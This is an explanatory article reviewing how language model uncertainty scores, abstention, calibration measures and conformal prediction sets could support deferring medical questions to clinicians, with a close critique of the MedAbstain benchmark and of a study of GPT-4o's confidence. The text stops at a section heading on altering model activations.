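# Uncertainty, abstention and calibration as a basis for deferring language model answers to people

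## What does it mean for a language model to defer when it is uncertain?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. People ask such models medical questions, and some of the answers are wrong. Deferral is one proposed safeguard, in which the system answers the questions it will probably get right and passes the rest to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to 1970, and medicine is a recurring example. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote that control should pass to human doctors when a neural network used for diagnosis has low confidence. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, wanted medical software to be able to answer "I don't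 know", much as a physician asks a colleague about an unusual case.

The case for deferral is based on reports that language models decline to answer more often, and are less accurate, when they are more uncertain.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question "What is the target of sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions, a model may answer G12C on one run and G12D, a different mutant, on the next. A system built on that model could show the user whichever answer it produced. The model could instead write that it does not know, which is called abstention. Another option is deferral by an external threshold, where software around the model computes a confidence for the answer and sends the question to a pharmacist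 if that confidence is below a cut-off, regardless of what the model wrote.

### Who makes the decision

When a model abstains, the decision comes from the same computation that would have produced an answer. Hendrickx and colleagues call this an integrated rejector. They call an external threshold a dependent rejector, because it uses the model's output to decide whether to withhold an answer. Developers can add a dependent rejector to an existing model, but it is only as good as the confidence score it uses. An integrated rejector can in principle do better, because training shapes answering and declining together, but developers have to build it into the model. The survey also describes a filter that rejects questions unlike the training data before they reach the model.

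A language model may abstain for reasons other than uncertainty. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and includes partial cases, such as a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess. It recommends abstaining when the question has no answer or leaves out something essential, when the model has too little confidence in its response, or when answering would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. A model may decline a question about a lethal dose even when it could give the correct figure, so a raw count of abstentions can include refusals made for safety as well as those made because of uncertainty.

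An abstention becomes a deferral only if somebody has arranged for a clinician to receive the question, and the clinician may not answer it straight away either. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed a key fact from medical exam questions and asked annotators whether a human expert would abstain. Under their guidelines, the answer was yes if a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order further tests.

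### Three quantities and two links

For each question, an experimenter wants to record an uncertainty score (a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong), whether the model abstained, and whether its answer was correct. Confidence, the reverse of uncertainty, is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the answer is correct. A model that abstains leaves no answer to mark, so a single run cannot supply all three measurements for every question.

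Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoided this problem by asking each question twice. They first gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and no option to abstain, and recorded its choice, its confidence and whether it was right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. For each question, they therefore had a decision to answer or abstain and a measure of confidence that the offer of abstention could not have influenced.

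Either an external threshold on an uncertainty score or the model itself can decide when to defer. A threshold works only if the high uncertainty scores fall on the wrong answers. The model does not need to be inclined to abstain, so one that never writes "I don't know" can still serve well. If the model decides for itself, nobody needs to compute a score, but the model's uncertainty must be associated with both abstention and error. Abstaining whenever it was uncertain would make nobody safer if its uncertainty were unrelated to its errors.

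### Where the scores come from

The score that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer token. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt ends with something like "Answer:", and the model assigns a raw number, or logit, to each option letter. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, turn these logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the logit of option i, and use the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest models of that time gave reliable probabilities in this format, provided that the prompt listed the lettered options before the model chose one. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the probabilities noticeably less reliable.

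Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the sentence grows. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the log-probability per token, though they concede that doing so has little theoretical justification. Token probabilities are also sometimes unavailable. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of one of their comparisons because OpenAI does not release token probabilities for them.

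Repeated sampling needs no such access. It means asking the model the same question, say, ten times with some randomness switched on and measuring the share of runs that give the most common answer. If six of the ten runs give G12C, agreement is 0.6. Counting matches is easy with lettered options but harder in free text, where "KRAS G12C" and "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" look like different answers although they mean the same thing.

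To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model judges that each logically implies the other in the context of the question. They then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), and compute the entropy as −Σ P(c) ln P(c). If a model doesn't expose probabilities, a simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as P(c), and it performed about as well. With this version, if six answers to a question about sotorasib give G12C and four give G12D, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and about 2.3 if all ten had different meanings.

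The method can group answers incorrectly. Asked when a broadcaster's digital service began, Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times also gets a semantic entropy of 0, a limit the method's inventors acknowledge. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nonetheless recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical workflows, partly because it requires no retraining.

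Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer in a separate pass and had it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the token probabilities did. Kadavath and colleagues combine this approach with token probabilities in a method called P(True). They show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token for "True". In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) count hedging words such as "perhaps" in the reply, without asking the model about its confidence.

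The last kind of score comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. A researcher can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from them whether the answer will be right. Farquhar and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the final layer's activations. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before the model generates one. Both methods need training questions with known answers, and both did worse on kinds of question that were missing from the training data. Still, activations may contain more information than the model's output. Kumaran and colleagues decoded activations just before the answer and concluded that token probability and stated confidence each capture only part of a richer internal signal.

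### How to judge a score

Ten invented answers, sorted by confidence, are enough to define the usual measures.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Six of the ten are right, so accuracy is 60%. Suppose the system uses every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and defers the others. It answers five questions, so coverage is 50%. Four of those five are right, so selective accuracy (accuracy among the answered questions) is 80% and the selective error rate is 20%. Coverage and selective error both depend on the cut-off, and plotting error against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve.

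*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on that curve. The first is to fix the coverage and minimise error. If a clinic's staff can review only a fifth of the questions, the model must answer the other 80%, and with these ten answers its accuracy at that coverage is 75%. The second is to fix the maximum error and maximise coverage. With an error limit of 20%, the model can give its six most confident answers, of which five are right.

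Discrimination is how well the score ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here, six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of them, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Most of the other five pairs include answer 3, which is wrong but has high confidence.

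Ranking answers better by confidence can matter as much as using a better model. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tried two confidence scores on a network that labels photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other. They point out that a confidence threshold only needs scores that rank the answers well, so the scores need not be true probabilities.

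Guo and colleagues call a model calibrated if, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If the answers in the table are split into two equal groups, the top five have an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.12. The bottom five have an average confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.22. ECE is therefore 0.17, and the model is overconfident in both groups. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

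Calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same or disappears. Subtracting 0.12 from each of the top five confidences and 0.22 from each of the bottom five brings ECE to zero without changing the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.60 also makes calibration perfect, but AUROC drops to 0.5 and the score becomes useless for choosing which answers to defer. Calibration starts to matter when somebody wants to set the cut-off by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of a referral.

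Published AUROC values vary a good deal. In free-text tests of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, all from 2023, Farquhar and colleagues report averages of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for both their probe and the entropy of the raw token sequences. Tomani and colleagues found that counting hedging words was little better than chance at spotting wrong answers from Llama 2, with an average AUROC of 0.53, although it helped to identify questions that have no answer.

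GPT-4o did better on its four-option questions. After Kumaran and colleagues rescaled its token probabilities using a separate set of questions, ECE was 0.046 and AUROC 0.90. The model was right 63.7% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of those, a small gain for leaving more than half unanswered. An external confidence cut-off that kept the same share should have reached roughly 94%, assuming that the confidences of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The estimate is rough, and the prompt may explain part of the gap, since it warned the model that some questions might have no correct option when all of them had one. Still, a model's confidence can evidently hold much more information than the model uses when it decides whether to abstain.

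### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a prediction set, a list of the answers that it cannot rule out. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models, and several of the medical studies rely on it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the following standard recipe.

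1. Choose an error level α, for instance 0.1, and put aside a calibration set: n questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions to come.
2. Choose a score that is higher the worse an answer fits the model's probabilities, and compute it for the right answer to each calibration question.
3. Sort those n scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 500 questions and α = 0.1 this is the 451st.
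4. For a new question, score every option and keep those that score no higher than the cut-off.

At α = 0.1, the set will contain the right answer for at least 90% of questions, on average over questions of the same kind. This share is the set coverage, which is separate from the share of questions that the system answers.

Two scoring rules dominate. LAC, short for least ambiguous set-valued classifiers, uses one minus the answer's probability. APS, or adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the one in question. For a question with five options they look like this:

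| Option | Probability | LAC score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

If calibration gives a LAC cut-off of 0.8, the rule keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.2, which here means A and B. APS computes its scores differently, so it has its own cut-off. If that cut-off is 0.9, the plain rule again keeps A and B. Angelopoulos and Bates use a variant that also includes the answer at which the running total crosses the cut-off, here C, so the set has three members.

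They introduce the variant to avoid empty sets, which can mislead anyone who uses set size as an uncertainty score. Under LAC, a set is empty when no answer has enough probability, as would happen here with a cut-off of 0.4. Kompa and colleagues read such a set as a form of abstention. Under the plain APS rule, a set can be empty because one answer has a very high probability. If option A had a probability of 0.95, for example, its score would exceed 0.9 and the set would be empty. A rule that deferred only large sets would defer neither case.

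LAC gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to miss the right answer too often on hard questions and include it more often than necessary on easy ones. APS reduces this imbalance but produces larger sets. In tests reported in *COPU*, a 2025 paper on text generation, LAC came closer to the intended coverage, while APS exceeded it. Many studies compute both. Ye and colleagues average the two, Machcha and colleagues report them side by side, and *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents before answering, also uses both.

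Set size is a coarse score. With five options and a LAC cut-off of 0.8, a top answer at 0.81 and one at 0.99 both yield a set of one, so a rule based on size treats them the same, while a threshold on the probability could separate them. But a set has an advantage over a single number when the question goes to a clinician, because it gives them a short list of answers to choose from.

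## What evidence links uncertainty to more abstention and lower accuracy?

The fullest medical evidence comes from MedAbstain, a benchmark that Machcha and colleagues built from exam questions. They measure uncertainty by the size of the prediction set. They report that larger sets go with lower accuracy and more abstention, and that adding an option to abstain raises uncertainty more than removing a key fact from the question does. Their tables support the link with accuracy fairly well for open models. Support for the link with abstention is weaker, and whether the added option raises uncertainty more than the missing fact depends on the measure used.

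### How MedAbstain works

The benchmark has 1,007 questions from MedQA, a public dataset based on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. The AMBOSS questions come in equal numbers from five levels of difficulty. Every question appears in four versions:

- the original question
- the original question with an option to abstain, at a random position among the answers
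- the question with a key fact removed
- the question with a key fact removed and an option to abstain

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, listed the key facts in each question, picked the one whose absence would make the known answer hardest to reach, and rewrote the question without it. The answer key stayed the same in all four versions, so a model that abstains gets no credit, even if the missing fact makes abstaining sensible.

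The open models belong to the Llama 3, Phi-4, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They include MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma. The closed models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano. All the models, open and closed, date from 2024 or 2025.

Each model answered with and without worked examples in the prompt (few-shot and zero-shot), and with and without an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought). In the zero-shot prompt, the researchers told models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it, which did not encourage abstention. In the chain-of-thought prompt, they asked for step-by-step reasoning but then added, "You only need to output the option." Because they asked for a single answer token, it is unclear how much reasoning the models wrote out.

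For the prediction sets, Machcha and colleagues used 30% of each dataset for calibration and the other 70%, about 700 questions, for testing. They aimed for 90% coverage and reported the average LAC and APS set sizes for each model, version and prompt.

### Does an option to abstain make models more uncertain?

Sets generally grew when the researchers added the option, but the option also gave each set one more possible member. With chain-of-thought prompting, the average LAC set size for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano rose by exactly one, from 5.71 to 6.71 on AMBOSS and from 5 to 6 on MedQA. Most likely these sets contained every available answer both times, in which case the increase carries no information about uncertainty.

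The table averages the zero-shot, chain-of-thought results on AMBOSS over 17 open models. If AMBOSS questions have 5.71 options on average, dividing set size by the number of options allows a fairer comparison.

| Version | Accuracy | Abstention | LAC set size | Options | Share of options in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | n/a | 4.34 | 5.71 | 76% |
| Option to abstain | 34.6% | 12.7% | 5.19 | 6.71 | 77% |
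| Fact removed | 32.0% | n/a | 4.63 | 5.71 | 81% |
| Both | 27.7% | 15.6% | 5.55 | 6.71 | 83% |

The abstention option added 0.86 to the average set size and the missing fact added 0.29, which is the pattern that Machcha and colleagues report. As a share of the options, however, the missing fact had the larger effect, raising the share by five percentage points, while the abstention option made almost no difference. Results on MedQA were similar, with a share of 70% for the original questions, 70% with the abstention option and 75% with a fact removed.

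The share is a reasonable measure, but the number of medical answers left in each set would be a more direct one, and the paper does not report it. If every set had kept the same medical answers and 86% of the sets had gained the option to abstain, the average set size would have risen by the observed 0.86. The rise therefore doesn't show whether the models' uncertainty about the medicine changed. Adding an ordinary wrong answer to the same questions would have given a baseline for comparison. Ye and colleagues, whose conformal method MedAbstain follows, kept the number of options constant by giving every question six, including "I don't know" and "None of the above".

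One comparison in the table does hold the number of options fixed. With the option to abstain present both times, removing a fact raised the average set size from 5.19 to 5.55 and abstention from 12.7% to 15.6%, while accuracy fell by about seven points. Set size rose in 16 of the 17 models and abstention in 14. With less information, the models became more uncertain, abstained more and were right less often, which is consistent with both links. This is probably the paper's best evidence for the link with abstention, though the effect is small, at about three extra abstentions per hundred questions.

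### What abstention does to measured accuracy

Because abstentions count as wrong answers, a model's measured accuracy can fall while the answers it does give improve. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model with about 7 billion parameters. On the zero-shot, chain-of-thought AMBOSS test, its accuracy fell from 45.9% to 24.9% when it could abstain, but it abstained on 56.4% of the questions.

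On the 700 test questions, these percentages correspond to 321 right answers at first. When the model could abstain, it did so on 395 questions and got 174 of the other 305 right. Its selective accuracy was therefore 57%, about 11 points higher than when it had to answer everything.

The improvement came with 147 fewer right answers. If the model's other answers stayed the same, those 147 were all among its 395 abstentions, so it would have been right on 37% of the questions it declined. Abstention would then have removed about 65% of its errors and 46% of its right answers, so the model was more likely to abstain when it would have been wrong, but not by much. In a clinic, staff would have received more than half of all the questions, including the 147 the model would have answered correctly.

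The 37% figure is an estimate because it assumes that other answers stayed the same, which is only approximately true. In the same test, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, abstained once but gave 22 fewer right answers than before. An extra option can evidently change which medical answer a model picks.

Qwen2.5-7B also benefited far more than the others. The eight open models that abstained on at least 10% of questions in this test were all from the Qwen families.

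| Model | Accuracy without option | Accuracy with option | Abstention | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.4% | 26.3% | 10.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7% | 28.9% | 23.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 24.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.7% | 43.1% | 14.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.1% | 13.3% | 39.3% | 21.9% |
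| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.6% | 26.4% | 14.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 28.7% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

If a model abstained at random, its selective accuracy would stay close to its original accuracy. Apart from Qwen2.5-7B, no model in the table gained more than three points. Two were less accurate on the questions they answered than they had been on the full set. Qwen3-14B declined almost a quarter of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was nearly four points lower than before. Some of that drop may come from changed answers rather than from abstaining on the wrong questions.

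The scoring rule also affects the correlations. Adding the abstention option enlarges the sets, turns some answers into abstentions and lowers measured accuracy. A chart that combines results with and without the option will therefore show larger sets going with lower accuracy and more abstention, even if the models abstained at random. Machcha and colleagues also plotted the versions separately, and the association between set size and accuracy was steepest when the questions had both changes and typically weakest when they had only a missing fact. The scoring rule would tend to produce that difference, because abstentions count as errors when the questions have both changes and cannot occur when only a fact is missing.

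### The results for GPT models

In the published tables for both datasets, all four GPT models have an abstention rate of 0% under every prompt, even on questions with a missing fact. By contrast, most of the open models abstained at least occasionally, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, abstained on more than half the questions under some prompts. If the GPT figures are right, those models provide no evidence that uncertainty is linked to abstention, because their abstention rate never varied.

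An abstention rate near zero is plausible, but exactly zero in every condition is harder to believe. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) used a different benchmark with a similar name, MedQAbstain, which replaces the right answer with "I abstain". State-of-the-art models rarely chose that option, even when the question itself was hidden. In *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026), however, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" on about 30% of difficult clinical cases with the right answer removed.

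Other GPT entries also appear to contain errors. For GPT-4o-mini on AMBOSS with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy and both set sizes are identical to four decimal places with and without the key fact. The same is true of GPT-4o on MedQA. Removing a fact from hundreds of questions is very unlikely to leave every average unchanged, so somebody probably copied results from one condition to the other.

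Another problem with the chain-of-thought results is that GPT-4.1-nano was right on 21% of AMBOSS questions with this prompt, not far above chance, and on 45% without it. The two uncertainty measures also conflict. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4.1's average LAC set on AMBOSS grew from 2.4 members to 5.1, which implies that the prompt made the model much less certain, but its average APS set shrank from 5.1 to 3.1, which implies the opposite.

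The LAC sets are probably very large because the cut-off reached 1, the highest possible LAC score. A right answer scores 1 when its recorded probability is zero. If this happens on more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the cut-off becomes 1 and every option passes. It could easily happen with a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer and is often wrong. The sets would still meet the 90% target, but they would be useless for deciding which questions to defer.

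Sets can also be too small. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B was right on only 17% of the original AMBOSS questions, yet its sets had an average size of 1. A LAC set adds answers in order of probability, so a set of one contains only the model's top answer. These sets therefore could not have contained the right answer for 90% of questions. Ye and colleagues reported set coverage, which averaged more than 90% for every model in their main comparison. MedAbstain does not report coverage, which would have revealed the problem.

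Machcha and colleagues recognise that GPT-4.1 doesn't fit their pattern and call for more work on the calibration of closed models. However, one of their examples doesn't match their table. They say that accuracy and LAC set size both rose on MedQA when GPT-4.1 could abstain, with worked examples and chain-of-thought prompting. In their table, accuracy rose slightly, but the average LAC set size fell from 4.56 to 4.47.

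### Comparing models and comparing questions

Even with perfect data, the paper's main charts could not fully support deferral, because each point is an average for one model under one set of conditions. The charts can show that models with larger average sets tend to be less accurate, but deferral requires that the questions with large sets be the ones a single model gets wrong.

Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions and its sets average 2 answers, while model B is right on 40% and its sets average 4. Across the two models, larger sets go with lower accuracy. But model A might be right 80% of the time whether the set contains one answer or three. Deferring model A's questions with large sets would then send work to clinicians without making the remaining answers more accurate. Inferring a relationship between individual cases from one between group averages is known as the ecological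 fallacy.

In part of MedAbstain, higher uncertainty is strongly associated with lower accuracy across models. For the 17 open models on the original AMBOSS questions, with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the correlation between accuracy and average LAC set size is about −0.92. Adding the four GPT models weakens it to about −0.32, mostly because of the problems with their chain-of-thought results. Without that prompt, the GPT models fit the pattern much better, and GPT-4.1 has both the highest accuracy in the AMBOSS table, 76%, and the smallest average LAC set.

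The association with abstention is weaker. For the same 17 open models with the option to abstain, the correlation between average LAC set size and abstention rate is about 0.5. With the GPT models it is about 0.2. MedGemma and Qwen2.5-7B had similar average set sizes (5.5 and 5.8), but MedGemma never abstained, while Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56% of questions.

Part of that correlation may also come from how the prediction sets are built. When a model puts most of its probability on the option to abstain, less remains for the right medical answer. If this happens on many calibration questions, LAC needs a looser cut-off to keep including the right answer, which makes the sets larger for every question. A model that abstains a lot will therefore tend to have large sets, whatever its reasons for abstaining.

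Adding four worked examples to the prompt cut Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on AMBOSS from 56% to 17%, while its average LAC set shrank only from 5.8 to 5.3. The examples included an option to abstain, but it was never the right answer. The model may have learned from them to avoid that option, largely regardless of how uncertain it was about each question.

The same group came somewhat closer to analyzing individual questions in an earlier workshop paper, *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025). They split the questions by difficulty and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values. Larger sets were associated with lower accuracy at every difficulty level, for both LAC and APS. Larger APS sets were also consistently associated with more abstention. For LAC, the correlation between set size and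 abstention depended on the prompt. With chain-of-thought, it was slightly negative at the two easiest levels, zero at the third and only mildly positive at the two hardest.

The paper does not state whether each data point in those correlations is a question or a model's average, so the correlations are inconclusive. It also reports that, averaged over the datasets, harder questions did not materially change overall uncertainty or abstention. This is a concern for deferral, since a useful uncertainty score would ideally rise with difficulty.

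The workshop paper also compares set sizes for right and wrong answers. Wrong answers had larger sets, and the gap was wider with LAC, so the researchers suggest using LAC to find likely mistakes and APS to decide when to abstain. This comparison is more relevant to a deferral rule. But if it pools answers from many models, weaker models will contribute more of the wrong answers and more of the large sets, which would produce a gap even if set size did not help separate right from wrong answers within each model.

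Some studies have tested the link between uncertainty and accuracy within one model, mostly outside medicine. Ye and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by the size of the LAC set that InternLM-7B, an open model from 2023, produced for each. Accuracy was 80% for sets of one, 60% for sets of two, about 40% for sets of three or four, 32% for sets of five and 13% for sets of six. Deferring the questions with larger sets would have raised this model's selective accuracy considerably, but it would also have deferred some right answers at every size.

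The same study shows that comparing models can reveal little about how uncertainty relates to accuracy. On a test of choosing replies in a dialogue, InternLM-7B was right 44% of the time and MPT-7B, another open model from 2023, was right 24% of the time, yet InternLM-7B had a slightly larger average set size (3.63 versus 3.59). Set size can therefore help identify which of one model's answers to trust even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

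*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* tested LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model, on 16 subjects, including anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Within every subject, accuracy fell as the prediction sets grew, and answers whose set held only one option were much more accurate than the model's answers overall. The paper recommends manual review of highly uncertain predictions in applications such as disease screening. The model is old, but the result compares uncertainty with accuracy directly. Together with the InternLM-7B figures, it makes the link between uncertainty and error more convincing than MedAbstain's averages do. Neither test measured whether the model abstained on the questions with large sets. Measuring that requires recording uncertainty and abstention for the same questions, as Kumaran and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

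### Would a clinician have abstained?

Machcha and colleagues also compared abstention with human judgement, using 50 questions in all four versions and answers from Qwen models. Annotators rated the importance of each removed fact from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (essential). The average rating was 2.39 and the median was 3, so GPT-4.1-mini had usually removed something that mattered.

The annotators then judged whether a human expert would abstain from answering the question without that fact. They said yes for 38 of the 49 questions they labelled (78%), and for more than 90% of the questions where the missing fact was at least helpful.

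The model abstained on seven of these 49 questions. Abstaining was appropriate for five of the seven, a precision of 71%. It should have abstained on 38 questions in total, so its recall was 13%. The researchers conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported, since the model answered 33 of the 38 questions that the annotators thought an expert would decline. The first half is not well supported, because on these figures the model's abstentions were no better than chance. Their precision was 71%, while abstention was appropriate for 78% of all the questions. Picking seven questions at random would have given between five and six appropriate abstentions on average, and the model made five. It abstained on two of the 11 questions that an expert could have answered (18%) and on five of the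 38 that an expert would have declined (13%).

Seven abstentions are too few to establish that, either. A 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 29% to 96%, so the model might usually abstain on the wrong questions or almost never do so. If one of the inappropriate abstentions had been appropriate, the precision would have been 86%, above the base rate.

The annotators' judgments also differ from accuracy because a clinician may want another test before acting even when the most likely answer is correct. Without chain-of-thought prompting or worked examples, GPT-4.1 still chose the original answer on 60% of AMBOSS questions and 69% of MedQA questions after the key fact was removed. Multiple-choice questions often contain enough other clues for a good guess. A model could therefore abstain exactly when it was likely to be wrong and still answer many questions where a careful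 doctor would wait.

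## Does a model abstain because it is uncertain?

A model abstains partly because it is uncertain. With a fixed prompt, it tends to decline the questions it is least confident about. But how often it declines depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the type of question, and it would have answered many of the declined questions correctly.

The main evidence that uncertainty causes models to abstain comes from Kumaran and colleagues. They measured models' confidence on 1,000 questions before offering the option to abstain, then altered one model's internal activations to see whether its abstention rate would change. Ling, Liu and colleagues argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026) that much abstention comes from the prompt instead.

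### Predicting abstention from earlier confidence

The 1,000 questions come from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Kumaran and colleagues had a small Gemma model write three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For example, the options for a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 are Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

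The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts decisions in the second phase, when the models could abstain, from confidence in the first, when they could not:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Difficulty here is measured by how often GPT-4o was right across 20 reruns with the options in different positions. Including difficulty matters because a model might abstain on questions that look hard without using anything like confidence.

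Confidence predicted abstention. For GPT-4o, its coefficient was −4.87 when it was the only predictor, so a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points when that chance is near 50%. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, but this estimate depends on what else is in the regression. The published coefficients for confidence alone put the 50% point at 2.746 / 4.871, or about 56%.

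The transition is also gradual. When GPT-4o's confidence is 20 points above its 50% point, it still abstains on roughly a quarter of questions.

The researchers compared confidence with three other possible explanations for abstention: the difficulty score, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and the question's topic and wording, which they summarised in ten numbers. With all the predictors in one statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in confidence changed the log-odds of abstaining by 0.99, about ten times the effect of any alternative.

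The margin is large, but some of the alternatives were crude. The ten numbers for topic and wording kept only 23% of the variation in the original representation, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions, which were then scored zero. Confidence also left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 means no better than predicting the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

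Abstention appears to involve more than the measured confidence. Kumaran and colleagues recorded activations in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025, before it had any option to abstain. These activations still predicted its later abstentions after the researchers controlled for both token probability and stated confidence (AUROC 0.77). Difficulty, topic and the spread of probability over the four answers did not explain this either. The researchers leave open what the extra information is.

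The other models showed the same association between low confidence and abstention, but they abstained at very different rates.

| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstention | Accuracy among answered questions | Confidence at the 50% point | Declined questions it would have got right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% | 50% |
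| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% | 59% |

The accuracies among answered questions are calculated from the published counts. The paper's text gives 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match those counts.

All four models received the same questions and prompt. DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate and abstained the most, while Gemma was the least accurate and abstained the least. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. A model's confidence helps predict which questions it will decline, but its overall abstention rate is a poor guide to its accuracy.

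### Changing the model's activations

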